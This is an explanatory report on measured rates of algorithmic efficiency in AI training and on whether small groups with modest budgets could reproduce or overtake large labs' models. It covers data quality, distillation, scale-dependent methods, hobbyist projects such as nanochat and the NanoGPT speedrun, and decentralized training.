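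Estimated efficiency gains for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The highest estimate came from a score that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute, but the underlying methods had not improved tenfold in that week. After a reader raised the problem, Scher excluded Grok 3 and one other very large model, which lowered the average to 44 times a year and left the median at 16.

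Scher also checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on most tests, which is roughly what a rate of 40 to 60 times a year predicts. But Alibaba trained the newer model partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, and Scher's figure doesn't include the compute for those larger models. The newer model also reasons at length before it answers, and uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run. The two base models were very close in ability.

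Scher deliberately counts such help because anyone trying to catch up can use existing models. His overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. One critical reader thought this estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, but agreed that 3× a year was too low.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. The contest holds nearly everything else fixed, including the training data and the model's size of about 124 million parameters. Compared with OpenAI's training of GPT-2 in 2019, the records imply an efficiency gain of 1.6 times a year, or about 30 times in seven years. Almost all of the saving during the contest came from doing fewer operations,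 and better use of the chips added only about 10%. Some of the winning tricks work only in models of this size.

Gundlach then added a rough allowance for better data, including higher-quality text, better-chosen amounts of it, and fewer wasteful repetitions. This raised the total efficiency gain to a factor of about 300, or 2.2 per year.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's lead author, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess was that efficiency improves 10-fold a year across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He admitted that his estimate might change from day to day. At a 10-fold rate, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a million-fold gain. Ho finds it hard to see how algorithms alone could account for this, since the two models have fairly similar designs.

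| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Cheapest image network at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared gain on an exam, early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5 |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |
| Gundlach | Small models with fixed size and data, 2019–2026 | 1.6 |
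| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Best guess for all training | 10 (2 to 50) |

Estimates in other publications from 2026 still vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, puts it at 3 to 60. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled several older estimates, including one based on the cost of running a model of fixed quality. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. This agrees with the 2024 estimate for training, which is somewhat reassuring, but the two quantities could easily have fallen at similar rates for different reasons.

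Post-training makes the estimates harder to compare. Companies rarely disclose how much compute it takes, so most datasets leave it out. Estimates based on loss on ordinary text may be too low because they miss nearly all the benefit of post-training, while those based on exam scores may be too high because they include the benefit but not the compute. The effect is large. Epoch AI credits the first reasoning models with a roughly tenfold gain on some science and math tests.

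### Better data

The researcher Beren Millidge thinks that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data. In August 2025 he argued that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have practically the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but are vastly more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge numbers of artificial math problems, programs and exam questions, which are close to the tasks on which people test models. Llama 2 may well be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but the tests don't measure that.

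Millidge also cited the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI labs as far as he could tell. He called his evidence informal and proposed testing the question directly by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment of this kind. It combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from across the same years, and found that most of the progress came from the data. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, which costs about $20 to rent, so the balance between data and recipes could be different in a large lab's runs.

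The choice of dataset also had a strong effect in larger runs by Nvidia, which trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens from each of three public datasets. The models averaged 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2 on the same ten tests, according to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later paper in the series that measured how much a model can memorise. That spread is larger than the gain from the network design change that the paper was written to study. The best dataset includes text that an AI has rewritten in several ways. Earlier work in the series found that a model trained on a fact repeated 100 times in the same words could still be unable to answer a question about it, but could answer once the wording was varied.

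Gundlach is only partly convinced by Millidge's view. Models trained on a newer educational dataset match GPT-2 with 3 to 10 times less text, but OpenAI also repeated GPT-2's training text many times and probably used the wrong amount for the model's size. Gundlach guesses that text quality alone accounts for a 2- to 4-fold gain. The test used for this comparison may also favour educational text. He finds Millidge's view more plausible for specialised benchmarks, such as difficult math.

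Better data probably explains much of the rapid progress on benchmarks, but it can't explain all of the gain that Ho and colleagues measured, because they tested models on the same general text, where training on artificial exam questions helps little.

Better data helps small groups reproduce old results, because some of the best datasets are free to download. It is less help to a group that wants to be first, because someone has to create examples of a new skill before a model can learn from them, and the labs pay experts a great deal to do this. Millidge takes the need for so many examples as a sign that current models still lack the core of learning that an AGI would require.

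### Learning from larger models

Distillation produces some of the largest apparent gains because the usual figures count the compute of the new model, the student, but not that of its teacher. By that count, DistilBERT was more than 30 times as efficient as BERT, although training it required BERT.

Synthetic data, meaning text that an AI writes for training, often works the same way. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, Microsoft is the most efficient developer, at 61 times the level of small developers. Its Phi models are well known for training on text that larger models wrote, so much of that advantage may have come from the compute used for those larger models.

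Steven Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the yearly fall in the cost of running a model of given quality. A reader objected that distillation should improve efficiency only once. Byrnes replied that the teacher models keep improving. A student distilled from Anthropic's Claude Opus 3.5 might need 100 billion parameters to reach a certain score, while one distilled from the better Opus 4.5 might need only 40 billion. The cost of running a model that reaches that score therefore keeps falling as long as somebody keeps paying for better teachers.

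A small group can benefit from the savings of distillation if it has access to a suitable teacher model. These savings support the claim that the group could reach AGI with borrowed tools, but not that it could do so from scratch. Because a student model can rarely go far beyond its teacher, distillation is also a poor way to overtake the lab that trained the teacher.

### What the improvements add up to

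In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) also tries to add up the known improvements one by one, and estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data. He attributes the largest gain, 2 to 3 times, to mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Five smaller changes together contribute less than 1.5 times, and he allows another factor of 2 for newer ones.

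He puts the remaining progress into other categories. Some changes let models handle much longer documents, and he doesn't know how to express their value as a saving. Another category is better data and distillation. Engineers also work constantly to make training run well on new chips, but a chip can't exceed its maximum speed, so these gains can't keep multiplying. Post-training methods and the ability to work with images have made models more useful in ways that a single efficiency figure doesn't capture well. One reader disagreed about post-training, because it lets a small model match a much larger one that lacks it.

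Byrnes thinks some higher estimates count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Seven years at that rate would improve efficiency by a factor of about 16,000, though Amodei was describing the current rate. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and can use only 40% of the larger cluster's capacity. If its engineers get back to 60%, they may call this a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who has already counted the extra chips would be counting that gain twice. According to figures a reader supplied, large training runs from 2022 to 2025 used between 38% and 55% of capacity with no clear upward trend, which fits this account.

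The same reader listed 15 recent techniques that Byrnes's main source had not tested, including Muon, a way of adjusting parameters that may be worth a factor of 2 by itself. Byrnes first estimated the total gain at 3 to 5 times, then raised it to 10 after such comments. He says he has no experience of training language models, so his total could well rise again, though it would have to rise a great deal to match a rate of 10 times a year.

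As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73, whereas OpenAI's 2019 run cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could consist of

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

These factors are his guesses, chosen to fit the total. Without the hardware gains, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9 times a year. This is close to Gundlach's 2.2, though both use GPT-2 as the starting point. So about 2 times a year looks like a better guide than 10 or 60 for a small model trained without a teacher.

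### When a billion-dollar result would cost $10,000

At late-2026 rental prices, repeating Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $1 billion. Suppose a hobbyist with $10,000 wants to train a model that is just as good. The run has to become 100,000 times cheaper. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year and nothing else changes, this takes

ln(100,000) / ln(r) years

| Gain per year | Years from efficiency alone | Years if a dollar also buys 49% more computing each year |
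|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 24.5 | 13.3 |
| 2.2 | 14.6 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 60 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

A group with $10 million needs only a 100-fold saving, which takes about ten years if efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, four years at 3-fold and two years at 10-fold. The last column uses Epoch AI's trend for chips, which rental prices haven't followed lately. The whole table also assumes that small runs gain as much from new methods as large ones do.

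These dates are estimates of when a small group could reproduce what a lab has already done, not when it could reach AGI first. The labs can also use every published improvement, in a run 100,000 times as large as the hobbyist's. The fastest rates also depend on having stronger models to learn from, which whoever reaches AGI first won't have.

A past rate doesn't show how much improvement is left, either. No such rate can continue forever. At 10 times a year, Grok 4's training run would shrink to a single operation in 27 years. Progress must slow down long before then, but these measurements don't show whether that will happen after another factor of ten or another factor of a million. *The Closing Window* warns that if progress continues unabated, one consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governments could then no longer control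 such AI by controlling chips.

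## Do the largest gains appear only in large training runs?

A person with $1,000 can test a new training method only in small runs. If the best methods look useless at that size, people with small budgets will discard them, and only the large labs will find out how good they are. The transformer produced the largest known gain of the past decade, and that gain grew with training compute. But the transformer's inventors needed only eight chips to find it, and its advantage already shows in very small runs.

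### Two curves with different slopes

Suppose an old method and a new one follow scaling laws with the same irreducible loss E:

L_old(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

L_new(C) = E + B × C^(−b)

If b is larger than a, the new method's curve is steeper, and the two curves cross at some amount of compute C₀. Setting the losses equal gives the new method's compute-equivalent gain in a run of C FLOP:

gain = (C / C₀)^(b/a − 1)

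If a = 0.05, b = 0.06 and C₀ = 10^20, the gain is (C / 10^20)^0.2. A run of 10^20 FLOP costs $200 at the rental rate used so far, and at that size the two methods do equally well. In a $2 run, the new method needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old one. In a $20 million run, it is ten times as efficient, and at 10^27 FLOP about 25 times. A hobbyist who compared the methods at one small size would discard the one that is better in large runs, and any scale-dependent improvement carries this risk. If the slopes were equal, a $2 run would be enough to measure the gain.

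### The transformer against the LSTM

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The figures below come from their November 2026 revision unless stated otherwise.

They began with ablations, in which they took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200. Moving the step that rescales the network's internal values had the largest effect, making training 1.87 times as efficient. A better rule for adjusting the parameters made it 1.67 times as efficient, and a better way of marking each token's position made it 1.44 times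 as efficient. The other changes they tested had smaller effects.

Multiplying such figures exaggerates the total. When the team reverted four components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55 times. The team suggests that an old component does worse in a modern design than it did in its original one.

The transformer's main predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. A transformer can compare every token directly with every earlier one. In runs of about 10^15 FLOP, the team measured a total gain of 7.9 times from the switch to transformers and the later refinements. They estimate that inventions they did not test add less than another factor of ten. So in small runs they can explain a gain of less than 100-fold, out of the supposed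 22,000-fold.

They trained both designs at many sizes and fitted a curve to each. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. That advantage was 29-fold at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A transformer with 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements barely changed the slope. Extrapolating the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team takes as the size of a notable training run in 2023, gives the original transformer a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM.

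### Balancing model size and data

The second large item is how to divide a given amount of compute between model size and training text. A developer can train a big model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020 OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for bigger models. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind found that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2.

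OpenAI's mistake wastes little compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, following DeepMind's rule cuts the compute needed by about 20% at 10^20 FLOP, by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, and by a factor of more than 40 at 10^25. The mistake came partly from small experiments. OpenAI did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model but very little of a big one.

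The transformer and the corrected balance together account for a gain of about 1,300 times. Later refinements and mixture of experts bring the total to 3,360 times.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and training it took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or 40 cents' worth of computing. The estimate for 2023 is for runs some 65,000 times as large, and extrapolating that far greatly magnifies small errors in the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP and changed the gap between the slopes by 25%, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The abstract of an earlier version, which they presented at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, gave 6,930 instead of 3,360.

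The LSTM's curve is probably less reliable than the transformer's. Thousands of researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Switching off one standard safeguard against memorising the training text lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, which is a large change for one setting. More tuning at every size might have made the LSTM's curve steeper, and the transformer's advantage would then grow more slowly.

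The researcher James Tillman raises a similar doubt about scaling laws in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). He doubts an estimate of how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency because the estimate extends DeepMind's balancing rule to a brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years.

Even if the total is uncertain, the difference in slope means that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model and on how fast compute grows. If labs invented nothing new and only made their runs bigger, the efficiency of their models would still seem to rise by about 63% a year measured against an LSTM, but would not rise at all measured against an ordinary transformer. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Tillman uses the first version's figures to estimate that efficiency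 improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, but would have improved 155-fold if every run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

The true difference may be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues count the gain from mixture of experts as at most 2 times at any scale. Tillman cites two later studies, one that found a gain of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. They disagree about the amount, but both found that the gain grows with compute.

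A hobbyist who waits for published methods to make an old result affordable may therefore wait longer than the usual yearly rates imply. A small group is better placed because computing has become cheap. A run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP now costs about $26,000. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that was close to the best of its time, in 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $8 million at $3 an hour. A group with $10 million can benefit from the scale-dependent improvements found so far. It would miss improvements that help only in runs above 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the largest it can afford.

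### The Chicago study

Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago went further in *LLM-e Guess*, concluding that improvements that help only with a lot of compute give much larger gains than those that help at every size. They took most of their estimates from other papers. Among the improvements that need a lot of compute, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts. Among those that help at every size, they estimated about 1.7 times each for layer normalisation (which rescales the network's internal values) and rotary embeddings (which mark token positions).

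They also trained small versions of GPT-2 themselves. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by a member of the team, describes a model with 165 million parameters on which layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and a faster attention program together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. The revised paper instead reports two models, with a combined gain of 3.5 times on the smaller (about 50 million parameters) but only 1.8 times on the larger (about 110 million). So even the improvements that were supposed to work equally well at any size helped the larger model less. Sparse attention and multi-query attention, whose benefits were supposed to depend on size, made training clearly less efficient on the smaller model and made little difference on the larger.

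These experiments are too limited to show much about large runs. The two models differ only about twofold in size, and the team stopped each run after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in a full run. They could not afford larger runs, and they did not train an LSTM or a mixture of experts. Multi-query attention is also an odd choice for a test of training efficiency, because its purpose is to make finished models generate text faster, which it did by a factor of about 12 in its inventor's test.

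Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of historical gains came from compute-dependent improvements. A logarithmic scale is fairer because gains multiply, and on that scale the team's own estimates give a little under 90%, close to what Gundlach and colleagues found. Josephson also writes that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate these improvements. That is a separate claim, because a method that helps more in large runs can still help enough in small ones for somebody to notice.

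The transformer is such a case. The Chicago team cites earlier research in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small sizes. But Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer nearly eight times as efficient even at 10^15 FLOP, which costs a fifth of a cent. They already knew which settings suit a transformer, but its inventors saw a large gain in their first published runs without that knowledge.

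### The machines behind AlexNet and the transformer

Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, trained AlexNet in 2012 on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that had sold for about $500 each. The run took five to six days. In 2017, a team at Google trained the original transformer on one machine with eight P100 chips. The standard model took 12 hours, and the larger one took three and a half days.

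| Model | Hardware | Training compute | Cost at late-2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 gaming cards | about 5 × 10^17 FLOP | $1 |
| Transformer, standard (2017) | 8 P100 chips | 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP | $7 |
| Transformer, large (2017) | 8 P100 chips | 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP | $46 |

The transformer already looked useful at this size. Foley and colleagues note that a leading rival translation system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, 23 times as much as the standard transformer. The larger transformer matched a combination of rival models that took about 50 times as much compute to train.

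Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet with Krizhevsky, used both examples in an interview in November 2025. He said that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips of the time, which he compared to about two of today's. He argued that research needs some compute, but that it is far from obvious that it needs the largest amount anyone has. He added that more compute does help a company trying to build the very best system, especially when its rivals all use the same approach. His company is betting that research can succeed without the most compute, but the hardware figures are not in doubt.

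The costs in the table are for single finished runs and leave out earlier failed attempts and the work of others. AlexNet, for example, needed more than a million labelled photographs, which a team led by Fei-Fei Li had spent years collecting. The eight P100 chips that Google's team used were also expensive then. Nvidia sold a machine with eight of them for $129,000.

Researchers sometimes propose an idea decades before the hardware exists to make it useful. They proposed the mixture of experts in the early 1990s, when nobody could train a network large enough to benefit much from it. Using it in language models later required new training methods and faster links between chips.

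### Recognising a steeper curve

A researcher can notice a steeper curve well before it crosses the old one. In the made-up example with slopes of 0.05 and 0.06, the new method needs 6.3 times as much compute as the old one in a run of 10^16 FLOP, which costs 2 cents, and 2.5 times as much in a run of 10^18 FLOP, which costs $2. Anyone who tried both sizes would see the gap shrinking and could predict that the methods will break even at 10^20 FLOP. A $2,000 run of 10^21 FLOP would test the prediction, because the new method should be 1.6 times as efficient at that size.

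Gundlach and colleagues measured their slopes in much this way. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017, and would cost about $1,700 even at H100 rental prices. Large labs also rely on small runs. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

The method can go wrong, as OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size shows. Tuning also makes comparisons difficult, because people have usually spent years finding good settings for the old technique and a few days on the new one. In a small run, the true gain might be only 20%, and one bad setting can hide it. Tillman points out that scale removes this problem. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a terrible first version would beat the LSTM in a large run, because it might be 100 times as efficient as the LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good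 version. A small group needs better judgement and more careful experiments to spot the same idea.

Small runs can also give misleading results. Tillman cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps at low compute but hurts once there is enough compute, and the coding company Magic has said that many tricks that work for tiny models fail in large ones.

Other methods may show no benefit below a certain model size. In the training that produces reasoning models, a model that never solves a problem receives no reward and learns nothing, so experiments on tiny models may produce no trend to extrapolate. Tillman thinks this kind of training is probably scale-dependent, though he knows of no conclusive evidence. A small group can avoid the problem by starting from a downloaded base model.

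Josephson's best argument for the labs is that their "small" experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is large by anyone else's standards. A hundred H100s running for a week do about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP and cost $50,000. Most new ideas fail, so a group needs to run many experiments. With $10 million, it could pay for 200 of this size if it bought nothing else, whereas a large lab can run that many at the same time.

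### Davidson's correction for growing compute

If past gains depended on growing compute, they might stop when compute stops growing. This is an objection to the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure progress over short intervals.

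In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and a better one in 2026 with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it concludes that its methods have become about three times as efficient. Part of that gain exists only because the second run was larger. To remove that part, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and the old budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times. The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two runs. It could be much larger in a comparison between today's models and an LSTM, where compute differs by many factors of ten.

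The slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured support Davidson on this point. Even the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows only about 1.5-fold when compute triples. But the errors accumulate, so a company that kept its compute fixed for ten such steps, expecting a 3.3-fold gain from each and getting 2.5-fold, would end up with about one-eighteenth of the total gain it forecast. Davidson is also guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

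### What a small group could see and use

Davidson's reassurance applies to a lab that already does large training runs. For a group with a thousandth of that lab's compute, the gap is large enough that an advantage like the transformer's would be about 15 times greater at the lab's scale than at the group's. If the group published a new method whose advantage also grew with compute, the labs would gain far more from it than the group would.

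To overtake the lab, the group needs a method with a thousandfold gain in its own $10 million run. If the method improves on the transformer's slope in the same proportion as the transformer improved on the LSTM's, it would be 37 times as efficient as the transformer in a $2,000 run, and the group would easily notice the gain. If its slope were twice the transformer's, it would be only a fifth as efficient in a $2,000 run but ten times as efficient in a $100,000 one. So unless the method has no effect below some threshold, a group that could win with it could also afford to discover that it works, and the ideas small groups are most likely to overlook are those that pay off only in runs they could not afford.

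## What have individuals and small companies built so far?

Individuals and small companies have mostly trained models that match ones larger developers had already built. The less they spend, the older the model they match. A hobbyist can now train a model equal to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, for about $40, while a small company needed about $500,000 to train one that predicts text as well as one of the best downloadable models of 2026. Most of the quoted prices cover only the final training run.

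### Matching GPT-2 and GPT-3

Andrej Karpathy released nanochat in October 2025. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code handle everything from training a model to running a web page for chatting with it, according to Simon Willison's *nanochat*. At launch, four hours of training on a rented machine with eight H100s (about $100) produced a model that could hold a simple conversation, and twelve hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2. By January 2026, beating GPT-2 took three hours. In March a contributor switched to a better public dataset from Nvidia, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* gives a later record of 1.65 hours, or about $40.

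The comparison with GPT-2 uses CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Guessing scores 0, GPT-2 scores 0.2565 and a perfect result scores 1. In September 2026 Hugo Vergnes trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters that scored 0.384. The training took 43 hours and cost $998, 25 times as much as the cheapest nanochat run. On a test with four choices per question, the higher score corresponds to a clear but modest improvement, from about 44% correct answers for GPT-2 to about 54%.

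Vergnes's price comes to $23 an hour, the cost of renting eight H100s, so it probably leaves out failed runs and certainly leaves out Vergnes's own time. Both projects also depend on work that other people gave away. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits, among other things, a faster attention program, the Muon optimizer and an educational text dataset, none of which he made. He also wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that many of nanochat's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun.

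*Speedrunning GPT3* describes CloverLM, a 4-billion-parameter model that comes close to the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions. The main run took about 1,600 hours of chip time on Nvidia's B300 and cost between $5,600 and $10,000. Repeating GPT-3's original training would cost about $600,000 at the rental rate used earlier. The team claims no new technique, having combined 4-bit arithmetic, a good public dataset and some known optimisations. CloverLM is still probably worse than GPT-3 at recalling obscure facts, because at 2 bits per parameter it can store about 8 billion bits of knowledge, while GPT-3 can store about 350 billion.

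HRM-Text, a model with a billion parameters, looks even more impressive for its price. According to *HRM-Text*, it cost about $1,500 to train and solves 84.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math questions. Its developers replaced the transformer with a different design, but they also trained it only on pairs of instructions and answers, which look a lot like test questions, and used no ordinary web text. The score therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new design. Larger models often write such pairs, and if they did so here, the $1,500 leaves out the cost of those models.

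### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best evidence of what individuals can add to training methods, because every improvement is public. When the contest began in May 2024, training a small model to the target loss on eight H100s took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 86 seconds. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, classified all the records with help from an AI model. Wang (2026) puts the record at 79.7 seconds in early June, just before a company's AI-driven research lowered it to 77.34. At $24 an hour for the machine, a run cost $18 at the start and costs about 50 cents now.

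Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed. One entrant, for example, gained 30% by switching to a newly released attention library. By METR's count, techniques taken directly from a paper or a software library made training 6.7 times as fast. Techniques that entrants adapted contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented contributed 1.6. Entrants had fewer existing ideas left to borrow as the contest went on. Only one of the first 20 records rested on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The gains also became small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025, and none saved more than about 4 seconds.

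The one early invention was Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters that keeps a few directions from dominating each update. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, introduced it in the third record. Chinese companies have since used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the contest's model. Muon shows that someone with very little computing power can find a method that works at a very large scale. But the large developers could use it as soon as Jordan published it, and OpenAI hired him.

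Although the training runs are cheap, the research behind them is expensive. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors in July and estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that most of this time went into ideas that failed. A 31-fold speedup equals about 340 improvements of 1%. At 16 hours each, they would have taken some 5,500 hours of skilled work, worth around $860,000. The 16-hour figure is probably too high for the early records, when there were more existing ideas to borrow, and METR warns that its estimate is very uncertain. Even a tenth of the $860,000 would be far more than the price of a training run.

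### Models that only solve puzzles

Some of the most striking results for small models come from ARC-AGI, François Chollet's set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy, but early language models did very badly on them.

In 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, and the researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built the Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million. Both models repeatedly apply the same small network to a draft answer, improving it a little each time. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the Hierarchical Reasoning Model at 2.0% for a cost of $201 and the Tiny Recursive Model at 7.8% for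 $252.

In August 2026 Pathway (2026), an AI company, announced that its 150-million-parameter model BDH-CQ had solved 29.5% of the public puzzles in the original ARC-AGI-1 set, with two attempts at each. Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* gives the score as 29.4% and reports that an outside evaluation reproduced the result. Running the model cost $0.0007 per puzzle, excluding training. A small OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Luna on its low setting, scored 34.2% at $0.008 per puzzle. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* puts the strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 97 to 98%, for $0.50 to $0.60 per puzzle.

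One person has gone further than Pathway on a similar budget. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, mvakde describes a small model that achieved that score at that cost. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt's entry reached 43% on ARC-AGI-1 by having a language model write thousands of candidate programs for every puzzle, which cost $40,000. The two results may not be on the same puzzles, but the drop in cost is very large either way.

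The fall was possible because the new models only solve one kind of puzzle. They take in small grids of coloured squares and produce another grid, and they can't read a contract or write a program. Their designers also give them much of what they need to know. A common trick is to train a model on rotated and recoloured copies of each puzzle, which teaches it that rotation and colour usually don't matter. mvakde used this technique, called data augmentation, and hated having to. A person who has never seen such a puzzle can manage without this preparation, and can also learn to cook or keep accounts.

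The scores also drop quickly when the puzzles change, as the two 2025 models' results on ARC-AGI-2 show. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in an unfamiliar interactive environment where it must adapt as it goes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes what the first two versions measured as "passive" by comparison. Pathway plans to try its design on the later versions.

Pathway's method might still be useful for general models. TechRadar reports that versions of its design with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters follow scaling laws like the transformer's. That suggests the design works at large sizes, but it gives no sign of the steeper scaling curve that anyone would need to overtake a lab.

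### Training over the internet

People without a data centre can pool their chips, but the computers have to keep exchanging updates to the model, and home internet connections are slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way, with uploads at 60 megabits per second, would take 5,000 years.

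Covenant-72B is the largest attempt, measured by total computing, for which there are good figures (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each participant trained a full copy of the model alone for 30 steps, then sent the others only the largest changes, 64 out of every 4,096 numbers, rounded to 2 bits each. It saved the remainder to add to later updates. This cut traffic more than 146-fold. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time, and each exchange took only 70 seconds.

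Anyone could join, so the organisers had to guard against cheats. A validator program checked whether contributions lowered the loss on samples of text, and a blockchain system rewarded useful ones. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with no more than 20 active at once.

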